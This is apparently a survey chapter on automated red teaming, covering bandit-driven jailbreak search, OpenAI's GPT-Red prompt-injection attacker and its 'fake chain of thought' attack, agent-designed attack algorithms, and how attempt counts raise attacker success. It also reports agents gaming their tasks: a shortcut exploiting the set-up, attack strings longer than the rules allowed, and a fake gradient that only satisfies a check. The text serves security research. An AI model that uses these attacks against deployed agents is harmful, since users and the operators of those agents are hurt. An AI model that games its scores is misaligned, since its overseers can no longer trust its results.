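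The program picks combinations by Thompson sampling, which balances those that have done well against those whose estimates are uncertain. It draws a random score for each combination from a bell curve centred on the estimate, with a wider curve for a more uncertain estimate, and picks the combination with the highest score. Suppose combination A has an estimate of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while B has an estimate of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. B gets the higher score about a quarter of the time. If B's standard deviation shrinks to 0.05 after more trials, this happens about once in 400 draws. The program also blocks any combination that has already succeeded, so the network can't score well by reusing it.

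Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials against each of three open-weight models. They tested a "subtle" setting, which explores more, and an "aggressive" one, which concentrates on what has worked. The table gives the attack success rate per attempt.

| Target | Random combination | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
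| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The comparison is well controlled because the ingredients, the attacker model and the judge were the same throughout. The aggressive setting more than doubled the success rate on all three targets, while the subtle setting raised it by 35 to 77 per cent. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* credits the larger gain to the system as a whole. The aggressive setting also found less varied attacks. Against Llama-3-70B, its 4,500 successes came from 1,052 different requests, whereas random combination produced 876 successes from 864.

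The bandit's training also carried over to other targets, to varying degrees. An aggressive bandit trained on Llama-3-70B succeeded on 55.5 per cent of attempts against Mistral-7B, nearly as often as one trained on Mistral-7B itself. An aggressive bandit trained on Mistral-7B succeeded on 25.4 per cent of attempts against Llama-3-70B, well above the rate for random combination but far below the 45.0 per cent for one trained on Llama-3-70B itself.

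The comparison with rival methods is less convincing. On the 400 behaviours of the HarmBench benchmark, the system found a working jailbreak for all of them on Mistral-7B and for 93.4 per cent on Llama-3-70B, while PAIR scored 52.5 and 21.5 per cent. But the rivals' scores come from an earlier paper, and the new system had up to 150 attempts per behaviour after 10,000 training trials against the same target. One training run took between 70 and 120 GPU hours, which a method that starts from scratch does not need.

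*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that also starts from known techniques but handles much more of the process. It chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 prompt transformations and 130 scoring methods to suit the operator's objective, then runs the attacks and writes the report. It relies on a general-purpose language model's knowledge of the techniques and on the operator's requests for changes, whereas the bandit learned its preferences from thousands of scored trials.

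Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a case study in which one operator used the agent to run 674 attacks against Llama Scout, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025. The attacks covered 68 goals and took about three hours. The success rate was 85 per cent, apparently counted per attack. The same language model, Kimi 2.5, wrote the attacks and judged them, so any error in how it defined success could have affected both steps.

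In the case study, Dreadnode did not formally compare the agent with expert operators. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a co-author of the paper, told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at unfamiliar attack surfaces and at social engineering that depends heavily on context. The study also did not test the agent's choices against random ones from the same library, the comparison that makes Zymet and colleagues' result informative. The 85 per cent could therefore reflect a good agent, strong published attacks or a weak target. Completing 674 attacks in three hours does show that the agent saves an operator a lot of setup work. However, a full assessment takes closer to days, and the model running the agent sometimes refuses to set up attacks on sensitive subjects because it classifies the operator's aims as harmful.

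### GPT-Red and self-play

An attacker trained against a fixed target may learn only that target's weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, trained against defenders that were learning at the same time, an arrangement called self-play. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), gives the main results, and Wallace and colleagues' paper explains the method.

Each round of training starts with an ordinary task for an AI agent, such as searching the web or repairing code. The training program selects a defender and a place where outside material enters the task, such as a search result or the body of an email. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the agent send a password to an outside address. GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original material, and it can test draft attacks on the defender a limited number of times. It sometimes receives a record of everything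 the defender did in response, and it often receives the probabilities the defender assigned to its words.

When GPT-Red submits its final attack, the program checks that the attack changes only what the threat model allows. An invalid attack gets no reward. If the attack is valid, the program inserts it and lets the defender continue the task. GPT-Red receives a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender receives one if it resists the attack and completes the user's task. If the defender didn't have to complete the task, it could get the reward by ignoring all outside material, which would make it useless as an agent.

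Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Using many defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's particular weakness. In an early run against nine defenders whose parameters were fixed, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it became good mainly at beating the defender it trained against. With self-play, later versions of the attacker were better against nearly all versions of the defender, including old ones.

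GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much computing power as OpenAI's reinforcement learning for a production GPT-5 model. Two tests outside the training tasks give some idea of the results.

In one experiment, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 used the same tools to attack a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. Each model had three independent runs. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to find successful attacks. GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, so its further training probably explains the difference on the harder scenarios, although ten scenarios is a small sample.

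The other test involved Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and was built by Andon Labs, a company that assesses how agents perform in practice. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation, then attacked the live agent. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false metadata to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

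This test was more realistic than most because Vendy is a real system and GPT-Red did not know exactly how it worked. However, it covered only one system, and OpenAI reports no attempt by a person or an untrained model for comparison. Posing as an administrator is an old trick, so a simpler attacker might also have succeeded.

### The comparison with human attackers

In GPT-Red's best-known result, OpenAI reports that it succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13 per cent for human red teamers. The scenarios came from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition in detail.

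The competition offered $40,000 in prizes and attracted 464 participants. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios where an agent used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. A participant controlled part of one outside source, such as an email, could see the conversation up to that point, and knew exactly which harmful action the attack had to cause. In most scenarios, the agent's final message also had to hide what had happened. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary to the user.

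Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues also counted the scenarios in which at least one attack worked. Participants broke even the best model on this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, in 13 of 37 scenarios (35 per cent).

This makes OpenAI's 13 per cent hard to interpret. If Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest share of broken scenarios, participants must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 35 per cent of the scenarios they tried it on. The 13 per cent therefore can't be the share of scenarios that people collectively broke in the original competition.

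Wallace and colleagues' paper suggests another meaning for the human figure, which is probably the average success rate of individual attacks. They took scenarios that already contained a human attack, removed it and had a model write a replacement, and they describe the results as average success rates. The choice of measure makes a large difference. Across all 13 models in the competition, people succeeded on 3.2 per cent of their attempts and on 12.8 per cent of the attacks they chose to submit for judging. The second figure is close to OpenAI's 13 per cent, but OpenAI's covers only GPT-5.1, so this may be a coincidence.

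If this reading is correct, the test compares an attacker that could test and improve its drafts for each scenario with the average quality of a large set of human attacks. It doesn't show what a skilled person could do with the same number of tries. Neither OpenAI's post nor the text of the paper gives GPT-Red's query budget in this test. The human effort was also uneven. Participants chose which models and scenarios to work on, and GPT-5.1 was added only for the second main wave and received fewer attempts than the other models.

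Another result supports this reading. An ordinary GPT-5.5 wrote one attack per scenario with no chance to test it, and its attacks did about as well as the human ones. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both used the testing tool the same number of times. I think this is better evidence of GPT-Red's ability than the comparison with people, because both models attacked the same target under the same conditions. Wallace and colleagues say the result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than human red teamers, who may find kinds of attack it does not try.

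OpenAI ran the test on its own copy of the competition, and GPT-Red is not available to outsiders, so nobody else can repeat the test. The target was also old by July 2026. OpenAI had trained several later models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, and the attacks became steadily less successful against those models. A fairer comparison would use a current model and give people and GPT-Red the same budget. Current human attacks should be available, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

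### Testing a model against the attacker that trained it

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own models more robust, and it used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. A direct injection is text in the user's own message that is meant to override the developer's instructions. An indirect injection is hidden in outside material, as in the competition.

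The figure is low partly because of how OpenAI measured it. The test environments were not used in training, but GPT-5.6 had been trained against the same attacker, GPT-Red. Thermometer encoding had looked robust for a similar reason. GPT-Red is a far stronger attacker than the one thermometer encoding's designers used, but GPT-5.6 may still have learned to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI's other tests of GPT-5.6 gave a wide range of results.

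| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the copied competition | Below 4% | Wallace and colleagues |
| Stored attacks that imitate the target's reasoning | 4.1% | Wallace and colleagues |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a task domain held out of training | 11% to just under 50% | Wallace and colleagues |
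| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0%, after correction of one grading error | Wallace and colleagues |

The range of 11 to 50 per cent comes from the hardest tests. In one, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of training. Label errors and ambiguous cases probably account for some of the failures. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, OpenAI also tried some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks on GPT-5, where more than 90 per cent worked, and on GPT-5.6, where fewer than 23 per cent did. That is a large improvement, but still far from 0.05 per cent.

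GPT-5.6's perfect score on human attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because people wrote those attacks in 2025 against other models. Someone attacking GPT-5.6 today could read its replies and adjust the attack.

Even the lower rates matter if an attacker can keep trying. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8 per cent of what it calls "stronger" injections still succeed, and that successes add up over hundreds of attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 98 per cent at that rate, compared with 5 per cent at a rate of 0.05 per cent. The true chance is probably lower, because a model that resists one attack in a scenario will often resist similar ones. The test on the copied competition also left out the safeguards that OpenAI places around its models in products.

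All but one of the table's rows involve attacks from GPT-Red or related attacker models. A stronger test would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, or have outside experts attack it. The test should include attacks that unfold over several messages and attacks hidden in images, since MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is weak at both. OpenAI still uses human red teamers, and one of its methods is to give GPT-Red an attack that a person found and ask for every variation.

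### Who found the fake chain of thought

According to OpenAI's announcement, an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack, the "fake chain of thought". Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The attack imitates that reasoning, so the target treats the attacker's text as a conclusion it has already reached. More than 95 per cent of these attacks worked on GPT-5.1.

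After MIT Technology Review published its article, a second group of researchers told the magazine that they had found an attack very similar to GPT-Red's at around the same time. Their attack was part of a winning entry in a competition that OpenAI had launched in August 2025. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the group first described theirs in a blog post, but this claim rests on internal records that outsiders can't check. Wallace and colleagues now acknowledge the other work as concurrent in their paper and call GPT-Red's discovery "independently novel".

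Participants in Gray Swan's competition had also used the idea. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the human attacks into 27 strategies, and "Fake Chain of Thought" had the highest success rate, at 4.3 per cent over nearly 14,000 entries. Their paper, which several OpenAI employees co-wrote, appeared in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's announcement. The competition involved indirect injections and OpenAI's claim is about direct ones, but the trick is the same. GPT-Red may well have found it without help, which would be impressive, but people had already found it too.

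## Automated design of attack algorithms

GPT-Red and the other attacker models write individual attacks, while people design the procedures that train and run those models. Other researchers try to automate the design of attack procedures. For example, running PGD on a photograph produces one altered photograph. Changing PGD's loss, as Croce and Hein did by hand when they replaced cross-entropy with DLR, produces a new procedure that an evaluator can run on any number of photographs.

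A good attack algorithm is more useful than a single successful adversarial image, but it is harder to test. A program can immediately check whether an altered photograph fools a classifier. To score an algorithm, the program has to run it on many photographs, and someone then has to test it on new ones to check that it does not work only on the first set.

### Searching over parts that people designed

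The simplest approach is to search for a good combination of known attacks. In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) built a pool of 32 operations. Six are attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, six limit the overall size of the change, 19 (such as adding fog) have no fixed limit, and one does nothing. Their program chains several operations, each starting from the image the previous one produced. Between operations, it trims the accumulated change to keep it within the limit.

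The search may vary which attacks go into the chain, their order, and the size of change and number of steps that each one gets, with eight settings for each of the last two. For attacks with a per-pixel limit, that gives 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 options at each position and about 90 million possible chains of three. The program looks for the chain $s$ that minimises

$$-\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\big[f(s(x)) \neq y\big] + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i$$

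where $t_i$ is the number of steps in the $i$-th attack and $\alpha$ is the price of a step. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a chain that fools ten more images by taking 200 more steps is a bad bargain. The program starts with random chains, keeps the better ones, and recombines and mutates them. People fix the pool, the length of the chain and $\alpha$, and each attack keeps its original loss.

On seven CIFAR-10 classifiers, robust accuracy was less than one percentage point lower under the chains than under AutoAttack. The difference was about two points on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes. The saving in computation was more impressive, with one chain taking 800 gradient computations per image compared with 4,850 for AutoAttack.

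Mao and colleagues also measured how much chaining contributed. An adversarially trained classifier kept 50.12 per cent accuracy under the best single attack in the pool, 49.58 per cent under the best ensemble, in which attacks run separately, and 49.18 per cent under the best chain. The search used the strongest attack twice and left out the weakest, so they concluded that a well-chosen pool is critical.

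Their most dramatic result came from attacks with no fixed limit on the total change to an image. Two defences that scored almost 100 per cent against each type of attack alone fell to around zero against a chain that applied fog twice and then altered individual pixels. The defences had evidently learned to resist those attacks only one at a time. Without a limit, though, the result is meaningful only if people can still recognise what is in the pictures.

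*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* introduces AutoAE, which builds ensembles like AutoAttack without an expert to select the members. AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble $E$ and repeatedly adds the attack $a$ and number of steps $t$ with the largest value of

$$\frac{Q\big(E \cup \{(a,t)\}\big) - Q(E)}{t}$$

where $Q$ is the share of images that the ensemble breaks. Suppose one attack would break 40 more images in 100 steps, and another would break 25 more in 50 steps. AutoAE adds the second, because 0.5 images per step is better than 0.4. It stops when no attack helps or the total would exceed 1,000 steps. The search varies only the choice of attacks, their steps and the size of the ensemble. The pool of 11 attacks, their losses and the limit on total steps stay fixed.

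Attacks overlap, so each one adds less as the ensemble grows. This greedy rule therefore guarantees AutoAE a success rate of at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best that any ensemble from the same pool could achieve in the same number of steps. The guarantee covers only the classifier and images that AutoAE used to build the ensemble, and the ensemble can still perform poorly if the pool lacks the right attack.

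AutoAE built one ensemble for each of two types of perturbation limit, using classifiers that ranked only 49th and 14th on their RobustBench leaderboards. The researchers then ran the ensembles unchanged on 45 leading defences. For 29 of these defences, they found a lower robust accuracy than any earlier evaluation had.

That is a good result for a program that had never seen those defences, but the improvements were tiny. Seven of the records were against the ten leading classifiers on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and the largest improvement among them was 0.09 percentage points, or nine images out of 10,000. AutoAttack had already found nearly all the failures that these methods could find.

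### Changing the loss and the defended network

Mao and colleagues' program and AutoAE both leave the attacks' losses and the defended classifier alone. An expert facing an unusual defence often has to change one or the other, as with the BPDA attack on MeanSparse. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, included both in their search. Their program may vary:

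- the attack, from a list of eight, and settings such as the number of steps and whether to average over random draws;
- the loss, including cross-entropy, DLR and several others, and whether it aims at a particular wrong label;
- the network, by deleting a layer or by using BPDA with one of three approximations.

The altered network serves only to generate candidate images. A candidate counts as a success only if it also fools the original classifier.

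The program first chooses the network changes by trying each possible location with a standard attack. It then builds a sequence of three attacks, choosing each for its success on images that the previous ones failed to fool. For each one, it tries 64 designs on 100 images, the best 16 on 200 and the best four on 400, then picks the top one. This takes 11,200 trials on individual images, whereas trying all 64 designs on 10,000 images would take 640,000. The program ranks designs by the share of images they fool, using the loss to break ties. People set the list of parts, the length of the sequence and a time limit, normally between 0.5 and 3 seconds per image for each attack.

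Yao and colleagues tested the program on 24 defences. It lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack on ten of them and did about as well on the rest. Some of the largest gains needed extra computation. On one of these ten, the program beat AutoAttack by only 1.35 points under the normal time limit, but by 47.21 points when allowed 30 seconds per image. The 50.8-point gain came from a sequence of eight attacks, while the standard sequence of three gained 38.1 points.

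The gains depended heavily on the type of defence. On five classifiers from RobustBench that relied on adversarial training, the program never gained more than 0.08 points, and all the attacks it found were variations on APGD. It did much better against defences that hid their gradients, behaved randomly or tried to detect adversarial images. AutoAttack's fixed settings are most likely to be wrong for these defences.

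One of the 24 defences was thermometer encoding, which Athalye and colleagues had broken by hand in 2018. To attack it with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), the program had to choose a smooth approximation of the encoding. In a separate comparison, an approximation that passed values through unchanged left the classifier with 18.5 per cent accuracy, while a small two-layer network left it with 3.7 per cent. The program can make that choice without an expert only because an expert had already invented BPDA and someone had included it in the program's list of options.

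In a harder test, Yao and colleagues used three defences to check whether the program could match an expert attack that was not on its list. The table gives the accuracy remaining under each attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search | Expert attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (2020) | 77.64% | 39.54% with three attacks, 26.87% with eight | 31.6% |
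| Gradient masking (2020) | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Detector (2019) | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

The program beat AutoAttack every time but beat the expert only once, with the longer sequence. It succeeded against the 2019 detector with a fairly weak attack. The detector flagged unusually confident predictions, which stronger attacks tend to produce, so an evaluator who ran only the strongest attacks could have missed this weakness.

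The attacks found by automated search were often about twice as fast as AutoAttack, not counting the search time. For one RobustBench classifier, the attack took 226 minutes and AutoAttack took 818. The search took another 761 minutes, so the whole process was slower than AutoAttack unless the attack was reused.

After breaking 13 defences, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argued in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Yao and colleagues' program adapted successfully to several defences, which shows that this was too strong. But Yao and colleagues claim only to automate an expert's trial and error, and they expect people to keep inventing new types of attack.

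Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack (A³), shares its abbreviation with a different method that Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) present in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. The 2022 method is a single attack designed by people, and it adapts how it runs without searching for a new design. It learns from early successes which starting points work well against a particular classifier, and it stops attacking images that seem hard to break so that it can use more steps on the others. Liu and colleagues report that it needs about a tenth as many steps as existing methods.

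### Agents that attack published defences

Yao and colleagues' program needs a working network whose layers it can remove or replace. Published defences often come as old, poorly documented code, which someone has to understand before running any attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested in *AutoAdvExBench* whether a language model agent could both understand the code and attack the defence.

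The agent can receive the paper that describes a defence, its source code, a working version that classifies images, and 1,000 images to attack. It must return altered versions of those images, keeping the changes within a fixed limit (8/255 for photographs). It can run any code, and the benchmark sets no limit on time or attempts. The researchers found it most effective to ask the agent to write a standard attack such as PGD and then improve it.

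To score an agent, Carlini and colleagues measure each defence's accuracy on the altered images, sort the defences from lowest to highest accuracy and plot the results as a curve. The more defences an agent breaks completely, the longer the curve stays near zero before it rises. If an agent returned every image unaltered, the average accuracy would be 85.8 per cent. When they need a single number, they count the broken defences, meaning those whose accuracy falls below half of what it is without an attack. A defence that starts at 90 per cent therefore counts as broken at 44 per cent but not at 46. Unlike the curve, this count does not show partial progress.

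The benchmark has 75 defences. Of these, 24 are teaching exercises from Google's self-study course on adversarial robustness that reproduce published defences in simple code. The other 51 are research implementations. Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 with suitable defences and public code, but could get the code to work for only 46 of them.

The agents did far better on the exercises than on the research implementations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75 per cent) but only about 13 per cent of the research implementations. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 13 exercises (54 per cent) and 11 research implementations (about 21 per cent). Results on the exercises were therefore an inflated measure of the agents' ability, and the two models' order on them was the reverse of their order on the research implementations.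 The size of the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is uncertain because the paper gives its research total as six in one place and nine in another.

Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four stages, which shows where Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on the research code:

| Stage | Defences that reached it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence as a function from images to labels | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
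| Carry out a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Carry out a many-step attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent could attack anything. Old software was a particular problem. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have.

The later failures are more relevant to attack design. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent could sometimes compute a gradient but never found a way to make it useful. In one case, it replaced the real gradient with the sum of the pixel values, which would satisfy a check that a gradient exists but gives an attack no useful direction. BPDA had been published seven years earlier, so the difficulty was probably recognising when to use it. Even giving the models a paper that described a successful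 attack on the same defence did not significantly raise their success rate.

These results are an outdated guide to what agents can do. The project's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, covers GPT-4o, o1, and versions of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but no models from 2026. *Claudini* still cites 75 and 21 per cent as the best results, although its own experiments use much newer agents. Those agents would probably handle old libraries better, but it is still unknown whether they can diagnose a masked gradient on this benchmark.

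### Agents that rewrite attack algorithms

The agents in *Claudini* instead write search algorithms in the tradition of GCG. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6 working through Anthropic's coding tool, begins with the code and scores of 33 earlier methods. It reads them, proposes a variant, writes and runs the code, and examines the score. The variant then joins the pool for the next round. The score is the loss that GCG minimises, and every method gets the same amount of computation and an attack string of the same length.

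The first experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that reads a written policy and decides whether a message breaks it. The agent developed its algorithms using one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 other requests, all concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best existing method succeeded on 47.5 per cent of these. Two independent runs of the agent, each with 100 rounds, produced methods that succeeded on 75 and 80 per cent.

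The 80 per cent figure is probably somewhat high. For each run, the researchers reported the method with the highest success rate on those same 40 requests, and the best of many attempts usually benefits from some luck. The best existing method was also chosen this way, but from a smaller group. Still, the agent's methods from the two runs beat it by 11 and 13 requests, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

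In the second experiment, the agent had to make small open-weight models produce ten randomly chosen tokens. Random text contains no pattern to exploit, so the task isolates the quality of the search. For a stronger comparison, the researchers also tuned each of the 25 best existing methods for 100 trials with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings. In its sixth experiment, the agent beat the best tuned method.

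The table shows average losses for Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the target models. A lower loss is better. Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 are Chinese models that the researchers also tested as agents.

| Source of the algorithm | Loss on training targets | Loss on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Strong existing method, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| Same method, tuned with Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
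| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Tuning greatly improved the existing method, so comparing a new algorithm with untuned methods would exaggerate its advantage. Results also depended heavily on the agent. GLM 5.1 did worse than Optuna, and GPT-5.5 was only slightly better on new targets.

The best algorithms also worked on a very different target, Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Meta's Llama trained to resist prompt injection. The researchers placed injections in 50 new tasks and tried to make the model answer "Hacked". The best methods from Claude and Kimi succeeded every time, compared with 82 per cent for the best tuned existing method. The agents had not used this model, or any prompt injection task, when they developed the algorithms. This is good evidence that they had improved the search in general, though only for white-box attackers.

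### Recombination and invention

The researchers next tested how much the agents relied on the library of earlier attacks. They repeated the random-token task but gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 only GCG. Claude's best loss on the training targets rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Claude's new result was better than the untuned method in the table but worse than the tuned one, which Claude had far outperformed with the library.

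Even in this test, the agents could draw on human work. They had GCG and internet access, and Claude found another published method online and used it. GPT-5.5 also noticed a second agent working on the same computers and tried to build on that agent's solutions, so the researchers rewound the run to an earlier point. An agent without access to earlier attacks might have done even worse.

In line with these results, *Claudini* reports that most progress came from merging published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas mostly concerned what to do when a search stopped improving, and one of these adapted a general optimisation technique from outside adversarial attacks. Claude and Kimi independently arrived at the same main idea, but they had the same library and the same score to improve, so they may have converged only because it was the most promising combination available.

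However, recombining methods involves more than tuning settings. Optuna could adjust the existing methods but not merge them, and it fell well short of Claude despite 2,500 trials. Yao and colleagues' program could combine parts, but only in ways that people had defined in advance. Claude could rewrite the code to make two methods work together, which used to require a researcher, and this was enough to beat every published method in the comparison.

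People also chose the objective, the budget and the tests on new targets, and decided when to switch between training models. Their supervision mattered because the agents sometimes improved the score without improving the attack. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that produced a loss of 0.04 on new random targets, the lowest of any method. The researchers excluded this shortcut because it exploited the task's set-up. Against Meta-SecAlign, it did worse than the best tuned existing method. Late in one safeguard experiment, Claude began using longer attack strings than the rules allowed. The training score improved, but success on new requests did not.

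*Claudini* suggests that the lack of fundamentally new algorithms may result from the experiment's design. The agents had to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a human researcher can examine a half-finished idea or study why one step failed. This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. They also did not include human researchers with the same library and budget, and much human work in the field combines earlier methods too. The results therefore cannot show that people are more inventive than agents.

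The difference matters most for defences with an unfamiliar weakness. Agents can improve an algorithm step by step when the loss shows which changes help, but a masked gradient may not show this.

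## Scale, cost and direct comparisons with people

AI agents now read email, browse the web and edit code, and MIT Technology Review notes that human testers alone struggle to keep up with all the attacks this makes possible. An automated attacker can send thousands of prompts in the time a person takes to write a few, but the extra prompts are useful only if some of them have a chance of working.

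### What repeated attempts can achieve

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 0.5 per cent, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. But the chance that 500 attempts all fail is $0.995^{500}$, or about 8 per cent, so the attacker has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50 per cent after 139 attempts.

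The formula applies to one goal at a time. Evaluators often have only an average over many goals, which can hide goals on which the attack never works. Suppose $p$ is 1 per cent for half the goals and zero for the other half. The average is still 0.5 per cent. After 500 attempts at each goal, the attacker will have succeeded on about 99 per cent of the first half and none of the second. That is just under 50 per cent of all the goals, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

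In general, if goal $i$ has success probability $p_i$ and the average over $N$ goals is $\bar{p}$, the expected share of goals on which the attacker succeeds at least once is

$$S_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^k\Big] \;\leq\; 1-(1-\bar{p})^k$$

The inequality holds because a given increase in $p_i$ adds less to $S_k$ when $p_i$ is already high. Using the average $p_i$ in the single-goal formula can therefore overstate an attacker's success but never understate it. As $k$ grows, $S_k$ approaches the share of goals for which $p_i$ is above zero.

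An evaluator who makes one attempt at each of 200 goals should expect one success whether all the goals are equally hard or half are impossible. Making 500 attempts at each of 100 goals would separate the two cases, because the attacker would succeed on about 92 goals if all were equally hard and about 50 if half were impossible. Even then, 500 failures on a goal do not prove that $p$ is zero, because a goal with a $p$ of 0.6 per cent would produce that result about 5 per cent of the time.

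The probability also belongs to a particular attacker. Suppose a publisher's chatbot refuses all direct questions about who committed the murder in a novel, but gives the name away one time in five when a user asks it to compare the novel with its sequel. An attacker model that asks only direct questions will fail no matter how many it asks. If $w_s$ is the share of attempts that use strategy $s$, and $q_s$ is how often that strategy works, then

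$$p = \sum_s w_s\, q_s$$

If the attacker model asks for the comparison once in 10,000 attempts, $p$ is 0.00002 and the model needs about 34,700 attempts for an even chance of success. If someone tells it to ask for the comparison in one attempt out of ten, $p$ rises to 2 per cent and 35 attempts are enough. More attempts can make up for a low rate of using the right strategy, but only if that rate is above zero.

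Real attempts are not fully independent, and an attacker that sends near-copies of a failed prompt gains little from each copy.

### People with and without programs

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Pearce and colleagues (2025) studied 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free platform on which people attack language models in puzzle-like challenges. A typical challenge is to make a model reveal information it was instructed to protect. The data cover 30 challenges over 400 days, ending in March 2025. Users could type prompts into a chat window or send them with a program, for which Crucible supplied sample code. Dreadnode runs Crucible and carried out the study.

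Only 1.97 per cent of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79 per cent of the challenges they tried. The success rate per attempt ranged from 28.14 per cent on the easiest challenge to 0.03 per cent on the hardest, which attracted 55,201 attempts, about a quarter of the total. At those rates, a user would need three attempts for a better-than-even chance of solving the easiest challenge and about 2,300 for the hardest.

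Users solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges on which they used any automation, compared with 47.6 per cent of those they attempted only by hand. In many of the automated cases, a person presumably chose the strategy and wrote a program to carry it out. The study is therefore mainly evidence of how much programs help people, and much weaker evidence of how people compare with an AI attacker.

Users chose their own methods, which makes even that gain hard to measure. Someone who can write a program to attack a language model probably knows more about such models than the average user, and might have done better by hand too. Users also varied in persistence. The median user made 18 attempts in total, the most active made 37,698, and 41.1 per cent of users never solved anything. Some people working by hand may have tried a few prompts out of curiosity and left. Automation had the higher success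 rate on most individual challenges, so a preference for easy challenges probably doesn't explain the gap, but differences in skill and persistence still could.

Mulla and colleagues also had to infer from patterns in the logs who had used automation. They divided each user's attempts at a challenge into sessions, starting a new session after any gap of more than five minutes. They labelled a session as automated if it contained more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it contained ten or fewer. A classifier trained on these labels picked out less obvious cases, and two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, then examined them. In the end, they classified 868 of the 19,823 sessions as automated.

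These rules partly define automation by persistence. A user who gives up after five prompts counts as a manual failure, while one who sends 2,000 counts as automated and is more likely to succeed even if each prompt is no better. Quick successes also count as manual, which raises the manual success rate, so the overall size of the bias is unclear.

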